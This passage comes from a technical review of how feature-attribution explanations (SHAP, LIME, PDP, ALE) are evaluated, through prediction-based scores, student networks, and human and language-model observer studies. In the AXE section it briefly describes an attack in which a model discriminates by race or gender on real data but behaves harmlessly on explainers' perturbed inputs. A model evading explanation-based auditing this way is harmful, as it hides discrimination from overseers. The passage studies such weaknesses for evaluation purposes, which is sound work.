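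3. Average the feature's value and its attribution within each group, and join the resulting points with straight lines.
4. Shift the curve so that it averages zero over the training inputs.

The prediction for a new input x is

g(x) = average output + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ)

where cⱼ is the curve for feature j. Suppose a credit model's average score is 0.50. If the income curve reads +0.10 for a new applicant and the debt curve reads −0.05, the rule predicts 0.55. It doesn't need an explanation of the new applicant.

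The score compares these predictions with the model's outputs on held-out data:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − average output)²

A perfect match gives 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score. The only quantity the rule fits is the average output, so it can't make up for a bad explanation.

### How much of the model the curves recover

The study used 13 real tabular datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four model families: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. It split each dataset into training and test data 20 times. The table gives average R² on the real datasets. "Scrambled" means the study shuffled the values on each curve, so the effects kept their sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. "Refitted" means it scaled each curve by a multiplier fitted with least squares before adding the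 curves.

| Method | Intact | Scrambled | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Scrambling makes every method worse than predicting the average, so the score depends on what the curves contain. SHAP's lead over PDP and ALE is statistically significant, while the difference between PDP and ALE is not.

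The last column shows that refitting corrects most of the error in LIME's curves, which are too flat because LIME penalises large slopes. Refitting also reduces SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead comes from the scale of SHAP's curves, and their shapes are only slightly better. Scale still matters to someone who adds up the effects without refitting, but a user who only wants to see whether risk rises or falls with age would gain little by choosing SHAP over PDP.

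Selbæk and Hammer dropped another real dataset because PDP did so badly on one of its models that the result dominated the averages. This omission favours PDP, and they acknowledge that it removed evidence of the failure their theory predicts.

### The additive share

No sum of one-feature curves can reproduce a model whose features interact. For example, the model f = x₁x₂ has an average output of 0.25 when x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. Each PDP curve is +0.25 at 1 and −0.25 at 0, so the rule predicts 0.75 for (1, 1), 0.25 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −0.25 for (0, 0). The true outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Every prediction is off by 0.25, and R² is 2/3.

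Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, the sum of the PDP curves has the lowest squared error of any sum of one-feature functions. Its R² is the model's additive share, the part of the model's variance that such a sum can reproduce.

The proof splits the model into a constant, one-feature effects and interactions. When features are independent, a feature's PDP curve is the model's average output at each value of that feature, minus the overall average, which is exactly the one-feature effect. The interactions average to zero at every value of any single feature, so no one-feature curve can capture any part of them.

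The additive share helps to interpret a low score. A score of 0.66 for the model above means that the explanation captures nearly everything that separate curves can, but the same score for a model with an additive share of 0.95 means that something is wrong with the explanation.

It also follows that refitting can't help when the features are independent, except by fitting noise. In the synthetic designs with independent features, refitting PDP changed R² by at most 0.4% for three of the model families and slightly lowered it for random forests. With a correlation of 0.30 between features, refitting raised R² by 1% to 2%, and with a correlation of 0.85 by 4% to 59%, depending on the model. Selbæk and Hammer suggest using this gain as a sign of dependence between features, since it takes little computation.

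They also conclude that leaving the curves unfitted lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of real tables. Their own results don't support this for PDP. On the real datasets, refitting raised its R² from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%.

### Why SHAP leads when features are dependent

SHAP scored slightly below PDP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It scored higher than PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are dependent.

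A small example shows how dependence can produce this difference. Let f = x₁x₂ again, but let each feature be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the features are independent, the PDP curves are flat, because x₂ averages zero whatever x₁ is. The SHAP curves are flat too. At x₁ = 1, for instance, the attribution of x₁ is 0.5, 0 or −0.5 depending on x₂, and these values average zero. Both methods get an R² of 0, which is the model's additive share.

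Now suppose x₂ always equals x₁. The output is 1 when both are 1 or both are −1, and 0 when both are 0, so it averages 2/3. The PDP curves are still flat, because PDP pairs x₁ = 1 with every value of x₂ in the data, including values that never occur with x₁ = 1. So PDP predicts 2/3 every time and scores 0 again.

SHAP with marginal sampling also runs the model on such combinations, but each attribution belongs to an input that occurs. At (1, 1), the value function is 2/3 with no features known, 0 with either one known and 1 with both, so each feature gets ½(0 − 2/3) + ½(1 − 0) = 1/6. The same calculation gives 1/6 at (−1, −1) and −1/3 at (0, 0). The rule predicts 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1 for the first two inputs and 2/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for (0, 0). All three predictions are correct, so SHAP scores 1.

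SHAP does better here because its curve for x₁ also reflects the x₂ value that accompanies it. The PDP score is therefore no longer an upper bound when features are dependent. On the real datasets, 48% of the individual results for the other three methods exceeded the PDP score.

ALE was designed for dependent features, so it should have clearly outperformed PDP. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions, which ALE handles awkwardly, may have cancelled its advantage, but they didn't test this.

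### When the attributions cancel out

Selbæk and Hammer show algebraically why the rule described earlier, which averages the attribution totals of nearby explained inputs, ignores the individual attributions. If Sᵢ is the sum of the SHAP values at explained input xᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the prediction is

baseline + Σ wᵢSᵢ = baseline + Σ wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − baseline) = Σ wᵢf(xᵢ)

Only the model's own outputs remain. The rule also gives a misleadingly good result on the inputs it was built from, because an input at distance zero gets all the weight and the rule returns the model's exact output. Its score drops on new inputs, and a reader might wrongly blame SHAP for the drop.

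The same kind of averaging does make sense for LIME, because each LIME explanation is a linear function that can be evaluated at the new input, so the prediction depends on the slopes. This version scored 0.463, below the 0.540 scored by LIME's curves.

Refitted curves have a milder form of the problem. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer replaced the explanations with the model's own outputs, averaged within each group of inputs, and refitted the resulting curves. The control scored 0.781, compared with 0.823 for SHAP. An invented explanation that divided each output, minus the baseline, equally among the features could also score 0.781, because its curves would have the same shapes as the control's and refitting would correct their scale.

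Equal division is much less likely to score well under the unfitted rule. With ten independent features and a fully additive model, it would score only 0.19. But when features are strongly dependent, even the unfitted rule may not detect equal division. In the example where x₂ always equals x₁, equal division gives exactly the SHAP values.

### Comparison with older metrics

Selbæk and Hammer computed five established metrics on the same explanations. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity compare attributions with changes in the model's output. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated the attributions are on a few features.

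They compared the metrics in two ways. For each combination of dataset, model and data split, they ranked the four explanation methods by each metric and correlated that ranking with the ranking by R². They also deliberately damaged the curves and recorded how often each metric scored the intact version better. In the table, "noisy" curves have random noise half as large as the curve's variation.

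| Metric | Rank correlation with R² | Preferred intact to noisy | Preferred intact to scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.452 | 0.940 | 0.998 |
| R² of the summed curves | | 0.932 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.035 | 0.957 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.433 | 0.757 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.012 | 0.368 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.003 | 0.341 | 0.283 |

Guessing would give 0.5 in the last two columns. Complexity and sparseness do worse because noise tends to inflate a few attributions, and both metrics give better scores to concentrated attributions. Benchmarks often list these two beside metrics meant to measure faithfulness, though neither was designed for that.

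Infidelity was better for the intact explanation than for the scrambled one in only 34.7% of cases. Selbæk and Hammer point out that scrambling preserves the sizes of the effects, and they think infidelity mostly tests size. The settings may also have contributed, because the changes to the inputs were small and random. For small changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is close to the model's slope. The curves give contributions rather than slopes, so even the intact explanation supplied the wrong quantity for this form of the metric.

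Faithfulness correlation is a retrospective test, yet it detected damage as well as the prospective score did, with no statistically significant difference between them. The comparison may even have favoured the prospective score, since the damage was done to the curves used to compute it. So these results don't show that a prospective test is better at spotting a bad explanation. Its advantage is that its result has a direct meaning: adding up the SHAP curves will recover about 80% of the variance in the model's outputs on new data of the same kind.

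Inclusion and exclusion areas were not among the five metrics, so the study leaves open how well they agree with prospective scores.

### AXE

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AXE, which also predicts a model's outputs automatically. For each input x, AXE takes the n features whose attributions are largest in absolute value. It finds the k inputs in the dataset that are closest to x on those features alone, and predicts that the model gives x the same output it gives most of them. The score is the share of correct predictions.

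In an artificial example, the data form four clusters at the corners of a square, and the model's output depends only on whether x₁ is positive. An explanation that ranks x₁ first scores close to 1, because inputs with similar values of x₁ get the same output, while one that ranks x₂ first scores about 0.5.

AXE never runs the model on altered inputs, which protects it against a known attack on SHAP and LIME. The attacker builds a model that bases its decisions on race or gender for real data but uses a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME create. SHAP and LIME then attribute the model's decisions to the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues tested ten such models, and AXE rated the correct explanation above the misleading ones for all ten. A metric that perturbs the top-ranked features did so for seven, and one that perturbs the lowest-ranked features did so for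 three.

These models were easy cases for AXE because each used a single feature on real data. If a model uses x₁ but x₂ always equals x₁, AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names x₁ as to one that names x₂. Like ROAR, it gives high scores to explanations that name informative features, whether or not the model uses them.

This also limits a later use of AXE. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should reveal differences between models that make similar predictions in different ways. But AXE uses only the model's outputs on the dataset, so if two models have identical outputs there, a given explanation gets the same score for both, however differently the models work.

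AXE isn't fully prospective either, because the features used to predict the output for x come from the explanation of x. An explainer with access to that output could select a feature for which the nearest neighbours of x happen to have the same output. The published algorithm also doesn't exclude x from its own neighbours, so with k = 1 and features whose values never repeat, x would be its own nearest neighbour and every explanation would score perfectly.

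### Same explanation, same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures for classifiers. For an input x with explanation e(x), and another input x′ drawn from the data,

consistency = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is also true of x′ )

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency asks whether other photographs with this explanation get the same label. Sufficiency asks whether all photographs with a zebra do, even those whose explanation mentions a baobab tree. (This is unrelated to the sufficiency score of DeYoung and colleagues.)

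Sufficiency is prospective because anyone can see whether the new photograph contains a zebra without an explanation of that photograph. In a census dataset, for example, one explanation of a low-income prediction was a rule covering everyone with no more than a high-school education. The rule applied to 7,438 test records, and the model predicted low income for 7,049 of them (95%).

For SHAP, however, nothing determines which other inputs an explanation such as (3, 1, 1) applies to. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore consider only consistency for methods of this kind, and testing consistency requires an explanation of the new input.

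SHAP is provably perfectly consistent, because if two inputs have the same attributions, the attributions have the same total and the model's output is therefore the same. LIME has no such guarantee. But SHAP's consistency comes entirely from the efficiency property, so invented attributions with the right totals would be perfectly consistent too.

Consistency is also hard to estimate when explanations rarely repeat. SHAP's estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03 on six datasets, although the true value is 1. Rounding the attributions created more matches and raised the estimate to 0.95 on the census data, but it stayed at 0 on a chess dataset. Keeping only the signs gave 0.68 on the census data and 0.33 on the chess data. These estimates reflect the rounding more than they reflect SHAP. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish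 a perfectly consistent explainer from one whose consistency is 0.5.

### Training a student on explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed rule with a trained network. Two student networks learn to imitate the model being explained, the teacher, from examples of its outputs, but only one also receives explanations during training. Neither receives them at test time, so the test is prospective. The paper measures the value of the explanations by how much more often the student trained with them agrees with the teacher on new inputs.

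In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation marked 10% of the words in a review. One training method taught the student to direct its attention to the marked words, and the other taught it to predict which words were marked. The table shows results for a BERT student trained by the attention method on 1,000 reviews, and retrospective scores for the same types of explanation.

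| Words marked | Agreement with the teacher | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | | |
| Random | 90.6% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Position code | 82.8% | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Attention | 93.9% | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The position code marked the first 10% of the words if the teacher's output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. This code made the student much worse. When explanations are withheld at test time, encoding the teacher's output in them doesn't improve the student's score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a student test that supplies explanations for the new inputs, so encoding the output could raise the score.

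LIME had the best scores on both retrospective tests but didn't help this student at all. Integrated gradients did worse than LIME on both tests but helped the student more. Across all students and tasks, the rank correlation between the student scores and the two retrospective scores averaged 0.39. Pruthi and colleagues attribute LIME's retrospective success to the fact that it fits its linear model to sentences with words removed, the same kind of sentences the retrospective tests use. These results are direct evidence that a method can do well on retrospective tests and poorly on prospective ones, at least for one kind of student.

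### What a capable student adds

Selbæk and Hammer object that the student's ability affects the result. A capable student can learn things from the training examples that are not in the explanations, and using a different student might change how the explanation methods rank.

Subtracting the score of a student without explanations answers part of this objection, since both students see the same examples. But the difference still depends on how well the student uses the explanations. With 600 film reviews in which people had marked the important passages, the attention method raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while the other training method lowered it to 75.2% with the same explanations.

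A student's agreement with its teacher can also rise when the explanations contain no information. For a smaller student trained on 4,000 reviews, random words used as explanations raised agreement from 71.1% to 75.8%, while LIME's words raised it to 77.1%. The gain from random words wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that little of LIME's gain came from its choice of words.

Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the student. Changing settings such as the learning rate and network size hardly affected the ranking of explanation methods, with an average rank correlation of 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.52 across different types of student and training method. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) suggests a partial remedy: giving the student a simpler network than the teacher's or less training data. This leaves the student more to learn from the explanations,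 but researchers still have to choose how weak to make the student.

The problem is more serious when the student already knows the task. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models could often predict a classifier's outputs from the task description and class names alone, and that explanations added little. Results from trained students also may not apply to people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes that Pruthi and colleagues' human and automatic results differed significantly.

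A fixed rule avoids these problems but can't use all the information in an explanation. SHAP values for many inputs may reveal that two features interact, for example if the attribution of x₁ is large only when x₂ is high. A good student could learn this pattern, but a rule that uses a separate curve for each feature averages it out. The fixed rule therefore measures how much a simple reading of the explanations conveys, rather than what a particular student can extract from them, which is what the student's gain measures.

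### Amortised estimators

A literature search found no prospective test with a fixed rule for an amortised Shapley estimator. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) compares the attributions from its learned estimator, ViaSHAP, with values from KernelSHAP run to convergence, as the FastSHAP study did for tabular data. Salvage's "classifying by explaining" isn't such a test, because its explainer processes the new image first.

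For tabular data, such a test would be easy to run by computing FastSHAP attributions for the training inputs, building the curves and scoring their sum on new inputs. A more accurate estimator might not score better, though. With 2,000 training inputs and 20 groups, each point on a curve averages about 100 attributions, so random errors would largely cancel out. Only errors that persist across similar inputs would affect the score much.

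The rule itself is unsuitable for images. The same pixel may show an eye in one photograph and grass in the next, so an observer could learn almost nothing about a new photograph from a curve relating that pixel's brightness to its attribution.

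## People and language models as predictors

A person who studies a set of attributions can notice patterns that a fixed rule would miss. In photographs of huskies and wolves, for example, the highlighted pixels may repeatedly fall on snow, which suggests that the classifier is using the background. Researchers test whether such insights are correct by asking people, and more recently language models, to predict the model's outputs.

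### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, an observer predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and then predicts the output after a change to the input.

For the earlier function f = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ with a baseline of zeros, suppose an observer knows that the output at (1, 1, 1) is 5 and that the Shapley values are (3, 1, 1). If x₁ changes to 0, the observer can subtract its attribution from 5 and correctly predict 2. If x₃ changes to 0 instead, the same method gives 4, but the true output is 3.

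Counterfactual simulation and deletion tests both use altered copies of an explained input. In counterfactual simulation, however, the researchers choose the change without consulting the attribution, and an observer must predict the model's output on the altered input. The test is prospective in the sense used here because the observer gets no explanation of the altered input.

Like the tests with student networks, both kinds of simulation need a control without explanations, because anyone who knows the right answers can predict most of an accurate classifier's outputs. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared predictions made with explanations to predictions made after seeing the same examples without them. For the forward test, they also chose inputs so that the classifier was wrong half the time, so always predicting the correct answer would score only 50%. Three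 earlier studies had tested people on the same inputs that the explanations covered, so the explanations could have revealed the outputs.

### Do attributions help people predict?

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates about the outputs of two classifiers. One classifier judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

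There were five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights to features, and Anchor gave a rule under which the model usually gave the same output. The prototype method showed a similar typical case, and the decision-boundary method showed edits that would change the output. The fifth combined the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The first two columns pool both tests, and the last two pool both datasets.

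| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Combined | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, those for LIME on census data and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons, so this is weak evidence that either method works. The margins of error ranged from 8 to 13 points, so the results are also weak evidence that the other methods don't work.

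The students also rated how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation looks right.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that the students always predicted without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Some students had also struggled to remember the examples, which they couldn't consult while predicting. Colin and colleagues therefore assigned each person to only one condition and let participants look back at the examples.

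They recruited 1,150 people online, and their main analyses cover the 723 who passed screening. Each participant saw three rounds of five training images with the classifier's outputs. Most also saw an attribution map for each image. After every round, they predicted the outputs for seven new images without any explanations. The score compares their accuracy with that of people who never saw explanations:

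utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. One control group saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier. This group shows whether any map at all would help, for instance by making people pay more attention.

There were three tasks. The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background. The second classifier distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third often confused two species of fox. The utility scores, combined over the three rounds, were:

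| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly on that task. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly on the leaves, but no method helped on the foxes.

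Colin and colleagues think this is because attribution maps show which parts of an image influence the classifier, but not which properties of those parts matter. If a map highlights a fox's ears, the classifier may be responding to their shape, size or colour. They support this explanation with their finding that attributions were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The explanation is plausible, but the three tasks differ in many other ways that could also account for the pattern.

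Colin and colleagues also compared utility with deletion scores. On the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. They conclude that faithfulness metrics are poor predictors of usefulness to people. Their evidence covers only the deletion metric, with six methods per task, and on the fox task no method was useful enough to test whether a metric could predict usefulness. These results are a good reason not to choose a method for human users by its deletion score alone, but there is too little data to establish that deletion scores and usefulness are unrelated.

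*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied the correctness of explanations by using simulated attributions, some of which pointed to the wrong feature. A moderate loss of correctness made people worse at forward simulation, and at correctness levels of 70% and 55% they did little better than chance. Even with fully correct attributions, only some participants predicted the model well.

### Eight Shapley variants in risk review

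Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the largest comparison of retrospective scores and human judgments for amortised Shapley estimators. They asked whether the choice of value function matters to people who review risky cases, such as possible fraud, and whether standard metrics predict which value function people prefer.

They compared eight value functions. Four follow the removal rules described earlier: a baseline of zeros, a baseline of averages, marginal sampling and conditional sampling. The other four also fill in missing features by sampling:

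- Uniform sampling draws values evenly from a fixed range.
- Joint-marginal sampling is marginal sampling with each missing value drawn separately, which also breaks the links among the missing features.
- Counterfactual sampling uses altered cases that receive a chosen output from the model.
- Filtered conditional sampling uses real cases whose outputs fall within a chosen range.

The researchers trained an amortised explainer for each value function, with a loss like FastSHAP's. They used the same kind of network throughout so that differences would come from the value functions and not from the estimation method. The five datasets had 6 to 54 features and covered maternal health, credit, income, home loans and card fraud. For each dataset, the researchers explained a logistic regression and a model built from many decision trees.

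The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and the raw data. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The same people reviewed cases under different conditions without knowing which value function was used. The statistical analysis adjusted for factors including the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience.

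The deletion score in this study uses the model's uncertainty instead of its output:

deletion = 1 − (1/d) Σ [H(xₖ) − H(x)] / [H(x_d) − H(x)]

Here xₖ is the input without its k top-ranked features, the sum runs from k = 1 to d, and H is entropy, which is highest when the model gives both classes a probability of 50%. The insertion score uses entropy in the same way. As in the ordinary tests, lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. One weakness is that entropy ignores which class the model favours. If removing a feature changes the probability of fraud from 95% to 5%, the entropy stays the same, so the score does not reflect the change.

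The "top feature" column below gives the share of cases in which the network and KernelSHAP, run with many samples, ranked the same feature first. The last three columns are odds ratios. Those for accuracy and confidence compare each variant with no explanation, and the one for clarity compares it with the average explanation.

| Value function | Deletion | Insertion | Top feature | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
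|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Average baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
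| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of an outcome. For example, if people called the average explanation clear 70% of the time, a ratio of 1.52 would raise this to 78% and a ratio of 0.68 would lower it to 61%.

Filtered conditional sampling had the best insertion area, 0.95, but participants rated it less clear than average, with an odds ratio of 0.68. Joint-marginal sampling had an insertion area of 0.75 but the highest clarity, with an odds ratio of 1.52. The zero baseline had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity, perhaps partly because it compares a person's age with an age of zero. When the researchers analysed individual cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with higher clarity or confidence.

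No variant reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are quite uncertain. For joint-marginal sampling, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without explanations, they could be right anywhere from 76% to 87% of the time with them. The model's error reduced accuracy much more clearly (odds ratio 0.19), probably because participants tended to follow the score on the screen.

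Confidence rose most with conditional sampling, counterfactual sampling and the average baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations which raise confidence but not accuracy may encourage people to rely too much on the model.

They also say that the networks matched KernelSHAP closely enough that differences between variants reflect the value functions. That is doubtful for counterfactual sampling, where the network found the same top feature in only 53% of cases, so estimation errors may have affected what participants saw. However, the three variants that agreed best with KernelSHAP on the top feature were also the ones people found most confusing.

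Participants in this study judged whether a case was risky while looking at the model's score and an explanation for that case. They never had to predict what the model would do on a case without an explanation. The results therefore show that insertion and deletion scores are a poor guide to how clear people find an explanation, but not whether they are a poor guide to how well people could predict the model. Clarity ratings can't substitute for a test of prediction either, since Hase and Bansal found no reliable link between their students' ratings and how accurately those students predicted the model.

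### Language models as observers

Testing people is slow, so some researchers use a language model as the observer, which requires turning attributions into text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a Shapley-based method to find the sentence or word in a passage that most influenced a model's answer to a question. They inserted the result into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence itself. For comparison, they asked the answering model to write its own explanations, either after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

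The observer, GPT-5-mini, received a question and one model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. It did this for 1,204 pairs of questions, with and without the explanation. The table shows how many percentage points the explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions for each of three answering models.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
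|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A randomly chosen sentence added only 4.5 points for Llama 3, so the attribution method's choice of sentence mattered. But the published prompts for the observer include the questions and not the passage, so a quoted sentence may help by supplying the answer to the second question, without showing the observer how Llama 3 works. The poor result for reworded attributions fits this explanation, since rewording can drop details needed to answer the second question.

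The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning. When the observer used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other two models, its accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama 3 itself. Most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage that would help predict any competent model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, designed a test that avoids some of these problems. Their score, normalised simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

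NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, so NSG is 30%. A negative score means that the explanations mislead the observer.

They applied it to explanations that 18 language models wrote of their own decisions. The inputs were short descriptions based on seven tabular datasets, such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job history. They took 1,000 pairs of inputs from each dataset, 7,000 in total. Both inputs in a pair were real cases, because artificial changes can produce impossible ones. The two differed in at most two features, because large changes can make the test depend on the model's world knowledge instead of its explanation.

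NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% when averaged over five observer models. It also varied by dataset, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 42.8% for diabetes. Even a perfect explanation wouldn't always reach 100%, because language models can give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B.

Their most useful control replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. If NSG measured only what an explanation reveals about a particular model, these replacements should have helped little. In fact they did nearly as well:

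| Explained models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise the differences, which are consistent and statistically significant, as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The similarity matters more for the validity of the test, because explanations from a model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining could provide about 90% of the gain. These replacement explanations may have helped because different models reason about these cases in similar ways, in which case they were partly accurate. Either way, a high NSG doesn't show that an explanation came from the model's own reasoning.

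### How much depends on the observer

Like tests with student networks, these tests measure the observer as well as the explanation. Hong and Roth repeated their Llama 3 experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, and the gain from the top sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Given the same sentence explanations, the two observers made exactly the same prediction only 29% of the time.

Explanations that help one observer can even make another less accurate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models with five observers, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The original explanations helped none of the observers. After further training of the Qwen models, their explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, but these were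 often wrong. Weak observers may still have benefited because their own guesses were worse.

Results from machine observers may not carry over to people either. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* repeated Hase and Bansal's census experiment with small trained networks in place of students. After 16 examples, the networks were 94.2% accurate with LIME and 82.3% without explanations, while the students scored 81.9% and 70.7%. The gains are similar, but the networks, unlike the students, also received a LIME explanation for each test input, which can reveal the output they had to predict.

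*CoAX* (2026) simulates people with different reasoning strategies and varies how many examples they see and whether they have an explanation at test time. This can help separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the reader, but only if the simulated people reason like real ones.

The seriousness of the objection depends on the purpose of the test. If a bank wants explanations for its fraud analysts, part of what it needs to measure is how those analysts read them, and it should run the test on its own model. If researchers want to know whether an explanation is faithful, dependence on the observer is a flaw, because an accurate attribution can score zero when the observer doesn't know how to use it, and one that is uninformative about the model can score well by helping the observer with the task itself.

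Controls help mainly with the second problem. Researchers can replace the explanation with a random sentence, a map unrelated to the classifier or another model's explanation. Any gain that remains doesn't depend on the explanation being right about this model. These controls can't show what a better observer would have learned from an explanation, so researchers also have to try several observers.

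### Forecasting without explanations

If the only aim is to predict a model's behaviour, explanations may not be the best method. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) train a network, which they call a behaviour forecaster, to predict a model's behaviour directly. The forecaster starts as a copy of a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It receives one prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts either how often the model would repeat its answer if run again or how much removing each part of the prompt would reduce the chance of that answer.

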